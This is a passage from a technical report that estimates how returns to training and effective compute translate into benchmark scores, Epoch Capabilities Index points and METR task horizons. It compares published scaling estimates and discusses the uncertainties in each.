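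Badly tuned small models may cause some failures. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, varied the learning rate and other training settings on models from 4 million parameters upward. With 4 settings per model size, they saw no scaling law even for loss, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Among their smallest models, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. Tuning every size equally lightly therefore tends to handicap the small models most, which makes the return on scale look larger than it is.

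### Training data moves the curve

Even a well-fitted curve from loss to score applies only to a particular kind of training data. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that a model's loss on a test follows its training loss through a power law:

L_test = K·(L_train − E_train)^κ + E_test

The two E terms are the lowest losses the model could reach on each kind of text, and K and κ are fitted constants. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, then used over 6,000 checkpoints to find what shifts this curve. Changing the training data shifted it substantially, and even removing duplicates from one collection shifted it slightly. Replacing Llama's transformer design with Mamba, which works very differently, had little effect. Model size and optimiser settings also had little effect.

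Two models with the same training data and the same loss should do about equally well on a test, even if they were built differently. If their training data differs, equal loss is a much weaker guide to test performance. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured test performance as loss on the correct answers, and accuracy can behave differently. One of their Mamba models never beat chance on ARC Challenge, although its loss on that test followed the curve throughout.

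When training data differ, researchers also have to choose a common text on which to measure loss, and that choice can reverse which training data looks better. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on another web collection, RedPajama. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, the RedPajama models scored higher than the C4 models at the same loss when loss was measured on C4, but lower when it was measured on computer code.

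If a developer switches to training text closer to what the benchmarks test, scores can rise while loss on general text stays the same. A forecaster who measures algorithmic efficiency by loss will miss this improvement when estimating effective compute, while one who measures it by scores will count it. Training after pretraining can also shift scores considerably without any change in pretraining compute, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes. Developers usually change both the text and the later training between generations of models, so a curve fitted to one generation may be wrong for the next.

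### From single steps to long tasks

Most of these benchmarks ask short questions, while the task horizon concerns work with many steps. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole. If the errors are independent, the model completes the task with probability p^n. The length at which it succeeds half the time follows from setting this equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms:

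p^n = 0.5

n·ln(p) = ln(0.5)

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

When p is close to one, ln(p) is approximately −(1 − p), so n is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can manage.

| Success per step | Error rate | Steps at 50% success (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 6.6 |
| 95% | 1 in 20 | 13.5 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 69 |
| 99.5% | 1 in 200 | 138 |
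| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make this their central argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, and point out that task length can grow exponentially while the gains in step accuracy keep shrinking.

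The formula allows steady growth but doesn't determine its rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that each doubling of effective compute lengthens the tasks a model can complete by 37%, which would require a 27% cut in the error rate per step. By Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a doubling cuts reducible loss by only 11.6%. If step errors fell in the same proportion, tasks would lengthen by just 13% per doubling. (The 27%, 11.6% and 13% figures are calculated from the published estimates.) Step errors may well fall faster than reducible loss, but that would have to be measured.

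The argument also depends on p being able to approach 100%. Gundlach and colleagues apply the same reasoning to MMLU by raising the fitted score to the power of the number of questions a task requires. No model in their data scored above 80%, so their curve levels off there, and the predicted chance of answering five questions in a row correctly cannot exceed 0.8^5, or about 33%. They expect a smaller effect on tasks where models reach higher accuracy. Benchmarks often contain ambiguous or mislabelled questions, so a ceiling like this may partly reflect errors in the test.

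### What happens when models take many steps

Sinha and colleagues tested step-by-step reliability with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion.

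All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. A constant error rate would imply a step accuracy of at most about 95% (arithmetic), well below its first-turn accuracy. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size didn't seem to diminish. With at most four sizes per family, Sinha and colleagues sensibly did not fit a scaling law.

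The models' accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, which breaks the assumption of independent errors. To find out why, the team edited the record of earlier turns to vary how many wrong answers it contained. With an error-free record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, though larger models largely overcame this effect of length. But the more wrong answers the models saw in their own earlier turns, the more mistakes they made, and increasing model size did not fix this.

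This effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. They were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the record contained. The team suggests two possible causes: reinforcement learning may train models to complete the task instead of continuing the text in front of them, and these models' input leaves out their reasoning from earlier turns.

The team also measured how many additions each model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, which did not write out its reasoning, failed at four steps, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, these results would imply about one mistake in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude 4 Sonnet, so both would have scored above 99.9% on a single-step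 test.

These figures come from an artificial task, and Sinha and colleagues call success on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. In practice, steps differ in difficulty, which also breaks the simple formula. If a model gets 99% of steps right in half its tasks and 99.9% in the other half, its average step accuracy of 99.45% would imply a 50% horizon of 126 steps. The actual horizon is about 180 steps, because at that length the model still completes most of the easier tasks even though it fails most of the harder ones (arithmetic).

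Models can also notice and fix their mistakes, whereas the formula assumes that any mistake fails the whole task. A programming agent, for example, can run its code, read the error message and try again. If a model with 99% step accuracy fixed nine in ten of its errors, its feasible task would grow from 69 steps to 693, even though its first attempts were no more accurate (arithmetic).

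## How many benchmark points does a doubling buy?

Epoch AI has plotted models' scores on two tests against their estimated training compute. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, and MATH Level 5 consists of hard competition problems. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, scores on GPQA Diamond rise by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, which works out to about 3.6 points per doubling. On MATH Level 5 they rise by about 17 points per tenfold increase, or about 5.1 per doubling, but the trend is much noisier.

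Neither rate can hold at every level of compute, because scores tend to follow an S-curve. Below 10²⁴ FLOP, most models do little better than random guessing on GPQA Diamond, and some do worse because they fail to parse the question format.

These rates also include the effects of everything else that differs between models. For example, DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, scored 42% on GPQA Diamond with about 10²⁴ FLOP, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% with roughly twenty times as much. Comparing models from the same family removes most of this problem but leaves few models to compare. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 45% with 70 billion parameters and 51% with 405 billion, which works out to 2.6 points per doubling of compute. Epoch AI lists uncertainties of about two and three points for those two scores, so one pair of models on one test is weak evidence of the true rate.

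### From single tests to general ability

David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) was an early attempt to forecast scores from compute. Owen fitted curves to public models from different developers. His best versions used the same curve for every model family, as Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sloth*. Forecasters can apply such a curve to a family they know nothing about, but at the same compute it gives a well-trained family and a badly trained one the same predicted score. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues describe Owen's result as moderate predictability and repeat his warning that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve.

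*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) looks for a general ability behind the individual scores. It covers 77 models from 21 families, tested on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmark scores and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The first three together explained about 97%.

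Within each family, the first component S rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

S = θ·log(C) + ν

Each family has its own slope θ and level ν. The line explained more than 90% of the variation within families, but families often have only three to five sizes, which makes a close fit easier to get.

Across families, compute alone predicted scores poorly. In one test, Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted the scores of 30 larger ones on tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly. Predictions from the components were far more accurate than predictions from FLOP. The curves, which the team published in advance, also predicted the scores of later models well, including the largest Llama 3.1.

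To make S easier to interpret, they converted each model's ability into the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. This is a form of effective compute, measured against Llama 2's methods. But S combines percentage scores on the eight tests, so it must flatten as models approach full marks, and the straight line can hold only while the tests still separate the models.

Researchers disagree about whether model families share a slope. Ruan and colleagues fit a separate slope for each family, which is difficult with so few models. Maia Polo and colleagues assume that skills respond to model size and training data in the same way in every family, and that families differ only in their starting level. If they are right, a better training method adds the same amount of skill at every scale, but if slopes differ, its advantage grows or shrinks with compute. The shared-slope model made competitive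 predictions in tests on 12 benchmarks that held out one family at a time, which mildly supports a shared slope but doesn't establish it.

Because training after pretraining also changes scores, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues) estimates the score that only the top 2% of finished models exceed at each level of compute. The estimates use about 7,000 versions of models released between 2022 and 2026, and an S-curve fits this upper boundary well. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary was 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA.

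The team then fitted the boundary to one period's models and checked it against the next period's. On four of the six tests, the share of later models above the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. Across all six, the share was off by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat boundary that ignored compute. These errors don't measure how far the models' scores were from the boundary.

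Mathematics was the main exception, because later models kept exceeding the boundary. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the best attainable score on MATH Level 5 rose from an estimated 3% to 94% over the period studied. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. An estimate of points per doubling on the mathematics test made early in that period would soon have been out of date.

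Zhang and colleagues also repeated the principal component analysis, and only the first component clearly rose with compute. This is a reason to measure the gain from each doubling on a single scale of general capability, where it is more likely to stay constant than in percentage points.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Ho and colleagues built the scale that later became the ECI. They relate scores to capability with the S-curve the ECI uses, score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the logistic function, C is again capability (not compute), and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope.

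Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A typical model had results on only seven or eight benchmarks, but models that share no benchmark can still be compared through others that overlap with both. For example, if an old model and GPT-4 were both tested on an easy benchmark, and GPT-4 and a new model were both tested on a hard one, GPT-4's two scores link the old model to the new one. They left out models with three or fewer results because these provided too little overlap.

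The scores alone don't determine the units. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would adding a constant to all capabilities and difficulties. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. Gaining one unit of capability then multiplies a model's odds on WinoGrande (the ratio of right to wrong answers) by e, or about 2.7. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has 2.65.

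The S-curve is a reasonable choice, but Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-out scores about equally well. With the straight line, a model would gain the same number of percentage points per doubling until it had solved the whole test. So there is only weak evidence about how gradually gains taper off near 0% and 100%.

### The return within model families

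To estimate the return to compute, Ho and colleagues used a second equation:

C = k·ln(F) + b

F is training compute in FLOP, b reflects the quality of the training methods, and k sets how strongly capability responds to compute. Doubling F adds ln(2), or 0.693, to ln(F), however large F already is. Capability therefore rises by 0.693k with each doubling and by 2.303k with each tenfold increase.

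The slope k was estimated separately within each model family. Models in a family share their algorithms and data, so b should be the same for all of them, and doubling training compute doubles effective compute. A line fitted to all models together would be steeper, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods.

The main estimate of k is 0.168, the average for three generations of Llama, which works out to about 0.12 capability units per doubling of compute and 0.39 per tenfold increase. This estimate excludes models that developers may have distilled, meaning trained to imitate a stronger model. When Ho and colleagues included those models, they could add Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, and the average fell to 0.1625.

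Comparing the same models on both scales lets us convert these figures into ECI points. Epoch AI puts the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 126.2, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-5 at high effort at 150. The two models are 1.05 capability units and 23.8 ECI points apart, or roughly 23 points per unit, so each doubling adds about 2.6 points. The same calculation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4 gives 2.8, so 2.7 is a fair middle value.

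This conversion is very rough. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which alone could put the result between 2.2 and 3.2 points per doubling (arithmetic). According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the score of 150 in the launch version was for GPT-5 at medium effort, not high. Epoch AI has expanded the index to 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models, and each new fit can shift the older scores slightly.

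The table's columns after k are calculated from k, and the ECI column uses 23 points per capability unit. The last column shows the increase in effective compute needed to cover the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Family | k | Capability units per doubling | Units per tenfold increase | ECI points per doubling | Effective compute from GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 2.9 | 340× |
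| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 3.2 | 190× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 1.9 | 6,300× |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 2.4 | 1,100× |
| Average of the three Llama families | 0.168 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 2.7 | 520× |

The values of k differ by less than a factor of two, but the effective compute they imply differs by a factor of more than thirty, because a given gain requires multiplying effective compute by e^(gain/k). At the average k, going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 takes nine doublings. By Ho and colleagues' figures, GPT-5 used about a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, which works out to about five times GPT-4's, or just over two doublings. Most of the nine doublings would therefore have to come from better methods.

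A tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to about nine ECI points. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates the gain at around one standard deviation of human ability, with large error bars.

### Back to percentage points

We can use the return in ECI points to calculate how much a doubling raises the score on a particular benchmark. Each doubling adds 2.7 to C, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(2.7α). This multiplier is the same at every score, but the gain in percentage points depends on the starting score.

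The scores in Epoch AI's illustration imply slopes of about 0.08 per ECI point for WeirdML and 0.20 for ARC-AGI. A doubling then multiplies a model's odds by about 1.25 on WeirdML and 1.7 on ARC-AGI. The gains in the table come from these slopes.

| Score before the doubling | Gain on WeirdML | Gain on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 point | 3 points |
| 25% | 4 points | 12 points |
| 50% | 6 points | 13 points |
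| 75% | 4 points | 9 points |
| 95% | 1 point | 2 points |

So a doubling can raise a score by anywhere from 1 to 13 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and the model's current score. A forecaster who knows both can make a usable estimate. But for a new benchmark on which every model still scores near zero, the difficulty and slope are uncertain. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method makes such benchmarks look harder than they are.

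### How reliable is the estimate?

The estimate of k depends on very few models. The three main families, all from Meta, contributed four models each. If the four families in the table were a random sample, the 95% interval for the average k would be about 0.11 to 0.22, or 1.7 to 3.5 ECI points per doubling (arithmetic). The true uncertainty is probably larger, because successive generations from one developer are not independent.

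Ho and colleagues could not explain the low value for Llama 3.1. Distillation could have caused it, since small models distilled from the largest one would score unusually well for their compute and flatten the line, but as far as the team knew, Meta had not distilled the smaller Llama 3.1 models. They trusted this estimate less than the others but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The low value of k is more puzzling given how Meta trained the Llama 3 family. Whitfill and colleagues point out that Meta trained every size on the same text, so the extra compute went only into more parameters. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, was therefore trained on far more data than is compute-optimal for its size. Going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters takes about 51 times the compute, but by Besiroglu and colleagues' constants it lowers the loss as much as about 270 times the compute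 would under compute-optimal training (arithmetic). On this reasoning, k should have come out high.

Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this in their work on task horizons by replacing each model's actual compute with the amount that would give the same loss under compute-optimal training. The same correction would lower Ho and colleagues' k for Llama 3.1 from 0.12 to about 0.08 (arithmetic), and it would also lower k for any other family with heavily overtrained small models. The return may therefore be somewhat lower than 2.7 points per doubling for a developer who adds parameters and data in balance.

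All four families also date from 2024 or earlier. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 on the ECI, according to Epoch AI, which is 12.5 points above GPT-5. Using k at that level assumes the straight line continues well beyond the models used to fit it. Ho and colleagues also assume better algorithms raise b and leave k unchanged. They acknowledge that an improvement could instead change k, and so help more at large scales than at small ones, but they had too little data to test this.

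A single capability number also leaves out differences between developers. Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test of understanding images. Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. How much a doubling improves coding or image understanding therefore depends partly on what the developer trains for.

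Developers may also optimize for the benchmarks themselves. Ho and colleagues compared capability estimates from benchmarks that leading developers report with estimates from benchmarks they don't. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, as much as a doubling of compute adds. But random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences that large, so this one may be due to chance.

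Whitfill and colleagues' task-horizon estimate provides a rough check. At the index's launch-time rate, it converts to about 2.3 ECI points per doubling, close to 2.7 given the uncertainty in both figures. But both estimates are based partly on Llama models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they shared no models.

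## How much longer a task can models do after each doubling?

An ECI point means nothing outside the index, whereas the task horizon expresses capability in hours of skilled human work. METR gives an AI agent each task several times and records how often it succeeds. As METR (2026) sets out in a note from March of that year, it models the chance of success p on a task that takes people a time t as

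p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β separately for each model. The task suite contains about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. METR gives each task in a large family less weight so that the family doesn't dominate the fit.

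### A test within two model families

If the horizon is a power law in effective compute, its logarithm is

ln Y = constant + γ ln A + γ ln C

where C is training compute, A is the algorithmic multiplier and γ is the elasticity. Models in one family share the same A. Plotting their log horizons against log compute should therefore give a straight line with slope γ. A family with better algorithms should lie on a higher line with the same slope.

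Whitfill and colleagues tested both predictions on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers varied model size while mostly keeping the training methods the same. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, using a method METR's Thomas Kwa developed to compare horizons across domains. For Llama they also measured horizons directly on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR normally does, and they advise giving those results less weight.

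This produced 30 data points. Whitfill and colleagues gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, then fitted a single slope to all of them. That slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for the starting levels, where 100% would mean that every combination followed a straight line with the same slope. After they adjusted compute for how far each model was from compute-optimal training, the share explained rose to 94.9%.

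The 0.454 estimate of γ comes from the adjusted data. At that value, each doubling of effective compute lengthens the horizon by 37%, and each tenfold increase multiplies it by 2.8 (arithmetic). Going from a one-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours would take about 16 doublings, or roughly 80,000 times as much effective compute (arithmetic).

The thirty points are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each model contributes a point for every benchmark, so the points are not independent, and Llama 3.1 comes in only three sizes. The uncertainty in γ also affects Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, which has a 95% interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year. If uncertainty in γ accounted for that whole range, γ would lie between about 0.24 and 0.58 (arithmetic). Some of the range comes from METR's horizon data, so the interval for γ alone should be narrower.

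### Does the return fall as models grow?

The lines on the original plot level off for the largest models, which have shorter horizons than a straight line would give. Whitfill and colleagues suggest that this may be because Meta overtrained the smaller Llama 3.1 models.

Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters takes 8.75 times the compute, but by Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, it lowers loss as much as 28 times the compute would under optimal training. Going from 70 to 405 billion takes 5.8 times the compute and, by the same calculation, lowers loss as much as about 9.4 times would. This adjustment stretches the lower part of the line more than the upper part, which makes the line straighter.

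Some curvature remained. Whitfill and colleagues therefore fitted an alternative in which the elasticity can change with compute:

ln Y = constant + m·(C^ρ − 1)/ρ

γ = m·C^ρ

When ρ is close to zero, the fraction becomes ln C and the elasticity is constant, as before. When ρ is negative, the elasticity shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in compute. The fitted ρ was negative, and this version explained 97.2% of the variation. An extra parameter always improves the fit somewhat, but this one explained almost half of the variation that the straight line had not.

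Even a slight curve matters in a long extrapolation. Suppose γ is 0.454 today and ρ is −0.05, a value chosen only for illustration. After four more tenfold increases in compute, γ would be 0.29, and doubling the horizon would take 11 times as much effective compute instead of 4.6 times.

Whitfill and colleagues treat the curvature as weak evidence of falling returns. They use the constant slope in their main forecast and the curved version as a robustness check. Their data cover about four orders of magnitude of training compute, and they don't consider the result decisive. That seems fair, because the data rule out a return that collapses within that range, but not one that slowly declines.

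### A second estimate from the capability scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides the pieces for another estimate of γ, although its purpose was different. To make their capability scale easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues took the models for which METR had published horizons and fitted a straight line from capability to log horizon. They used a random 60% of the models for the fit and kept the rest to test it. The result was

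horizon in minutes = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

where C is now capability, not compute. One extra unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40, and 0.19 units double it (arithmetic). The line had an R² of 0.85. By comparison, scores on GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified, although it tests software work, predicted horizons worse than simply guessing the average would have.

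The table compares the formula's horizons with METR's own, all in minutes. METR's come from its original task suite and from the larger one that replaced it in January 2026.

| Model | Capability | Formula (arithmetic) | METR, original suite | METR, larger suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 | 101 |
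| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 | 214 |

The formula is roughly right over a fiftyfold range, but its estimate for Claude Opus 4 is half of METR's figure or less. Claude models tend to be better at coding than their general capability suggests, and METR's tasks are mostly software work.

Capability rises by k for each unit of ln(F), where F is training compute, and the log horizon rises by 3.69 for each unit of capability. The elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute is therefore their product, 3.69k. All the figures in the table are calculated from the values of k in the previous section.

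| Source of the estimate | Elasticity | Horizon growth per doubling | Horizon growth per tenfold increase | Effective compute to double the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.66 | 1.58× | 4.6× | 2.8× |
| Llama 2 | 0.74 | 1.67× | 5.5× | 2.6× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 1.36× | 2.8× | 4.8× |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.55 | 1.47× | 3.6× | 3.5× |
| Average of the three Llama families | 0.62 | 1.54× | 4.2× | 3.1× |
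| Whitfill and colleagues | 0.454 | 1.37× | 2.8× | 4.6× |

The agreement is closest for Llama 3.1, where the elasticity of 0.44 nearly equals Whitfill and colleagues' 0.454, but this match is partly a coincidence. Whitfill and colleagues' figure uses compute adjusted for optimality, while Ho and colleagues used actual compute. The same adjustment would reduce the Llama 3.1 elasticity to about 0.3 (arithmetic).

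The two estimates also share much of their data. Both use benchmark scores for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the only families in Whitfill and colleagues' test, and both rely on METR's work to translate scores into hours. Whitfill and colleagues converted scores into horizons directly, while Ho and colleagues went through a capability scale. Ho and colleagues' estimate adds only the first two Llama generations, which give the highest values.

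The slope of 3.69 may also be too steep for this purpose, because Ho and colleagues fitted it across models from different years. Developers have increasingly trained newer models to carry out long tasks with tools, which may lengthen horizons by more than it raises scores on ordinary benchmarks. A larger model trained with the same methods would not get that extra gain. The check therefore supports a γ of about a half, but it is not precise enough to fix the second decimal place. Even the difference between 0.454 and 0.62 is large over a long stretch. Going from an hour to a working month takes about 80,000 times the effective compute if γ is 0.454 and about 4,000 times if it is 0.62 (arithmetic).

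Two later papers draw on the 2025 estimate by Whitfill and colleagues. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses their figure of 46% for the share of horizon growth that comes from better algorithms, and allows it to range from 31% to 71%. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, cite the same work as evidence for a power law, but note that some of the horizons were inferred from benchmarks.

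Fogelson and colleagues also suggest that a power law might arise because the feasible length of a task is roughly proportional to one divided by the error rate per step, and errors typically fall as a power of compute. This explains the power-law form better than the size of the exponent. A γ of 0.454 would still require step errors to fall much faster than loss does, or larger models to recover from more of their mistakes.

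Under a power law, if two developers use the same algorithms and one always has ten times the compute, its models will always have a horizon 2.8 times as long, so the gap in hours keeps growing. On tasks of a fixed length, however, both developers' success rates approach 100%, so the gap in success rates eventually closes. Fogelson and colleagues stress that whether a lead lasts can depend on which of these measures people care about.

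### What METR's tasks can and cannot measure

The elasticity γ is a slope on logarithmic axes, so if every recorded task length were 25% too long, every horizon would also be 25% too long and γ would stay the same. γ would change if the percentage error grew with task length. For example, if a task's true length rose only as the 0.9 power of its recorded length, γ would fall from 0.454 to about 0.41 (0.454 × 0.9).

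METR has little evidence about the longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. It had measured human times for only five of these 31 and used estimates for the rest. None of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models could do almost everything in it.

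Changing the tasks also shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023, from 165 days to 131. On the new suite, its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

This matters for the second estimate of γ because Ho and colleagues used horizons from the original suite. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 capability units apart, and from one to the other the horizon grew 26-fold on the original suite and 61-fold on the new one. A line through just those two models would have a slope of 3.1 on the original suite and 3.9 on the new one. At the average k, the elasticity would rise from 0.52 to 0.66 (all calculated here), even though the models and their compute are the same.

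In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its program had penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the suite, so flattening its curve moves its 50% point to longer tasks. For weak models, the mistake tended to shorten the horizon. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.5 had gone from 289 minutes on the original suite to 320 on the new one, and was at about 294 minutes in METR's data file in October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

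When a model is near the limit of what METR's task suite can measure, a few results can greatly change its estimated time horizon. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, but leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced this to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from five AI research tasks that the suite takes from the RE-Bench benchmark. On one of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded every time and Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate. At a γ of 0.454, the gap between the two horizons corresponds to about 1.6 doublings of effective compute (our calculation).

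Failures on easy tasks can also raise a model's estimated 50% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The unexpected failures had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. In data this noisy, the longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates. To gauge the effect, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. METR has little confidence in this figure and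 says it cannot rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

METR regards the choice of tasks as a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these analysis decisions. In a January note published by METR (2026), a main contributor to the original horizon study estimates that the error is usually about a factor of two in either direction, and more for recent models. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. According to the note, horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, so a horizon of several hours describes only the kind of work in the suite.

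These problems hardly affect the data behind 0.454. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, when a leading model such as GPT-4o had a horizon of about five minutes on METR's tasks, well within the range the suite covers. But these problems make it hard to check whether γ still holds for models with horizons of days. METR sets a 16-hour limit for reliable measurements, and above it forecasters have no good data to compare with forecasts based on γ.

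### Success half the time, or four times in five

A 50% chance of success is too low for much practical work, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon. It comes from the same fitted curve:

80% horizon = h·(1/4)^(1/β)

If β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon. Both then grow by the same factor with each doubling of effective compute, so the same γ applies to both. The evidence mostly supports a shared β. METR finds very similar growth trends at the two levels, and when it tested curves on task families left out of the fit, using a single β for all models gave the best predictions.

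The 80% horizon, however, comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. That curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit its top and bottom independently, and a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. METR's alternative curves raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100% while lowering their 50% horizons. According to an estimate in the January note, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths to measure a 99% horizon.

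The fitted curve also shows how much a doubling changes the chance of success on a particular task. For Opus 4.6, METR's standard fit gives a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. With γ at 0.454, doubling effective compute would raise the chance of success on a 12-hour task from 50% to only about 55%. Raising it to 80% would take about 170 times the effective compute. METR's fit with a single β puts the two horizons closer together, at about 8.4 and 1.6 hours. On that curve, going from 50% to 80% on an 8.4-hour task would take about 38 times the effective compute. The β of 0.6, the 55% and the compute multiples are this report's calculations.

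## Can the effect of compute be separated from that of better algorithms?

The estimates of k and γ so far come from model families trained with mostly the same methods. At the frontier, each generation of models gets more compute and better methods at once, and both have grown so steadily that a regression over time can hardly separate their effects.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the capability of leading models rises by 0.55 units a year. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, its natural logarithm rises by 1.43. If k, the capability gained per unit of log compute, is 0.168, compute accounts for 0.24 units of the yearly gain and better methods for the other 0.31. If k is 0.30, compute accounts for 0.43 and methods for only 0.12. Both splits fit the trend equally well, as does any k between zero and 0.38, the value at which compute would account for the entire gain.

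Only models that depart from the trend, such as a small model released late, can help researchers decide between these splits. Researchers have used such models in several ways, and their central estimates of algorithmic progress range from under 3-fold to almost 60-fold a year.

### Algorithmic progress as a remainder

One approach takes γ from model families and works backwards. Rearranging g_Y = γ(g_C + g_A) gives

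g_A = g_Y/γ − g_C

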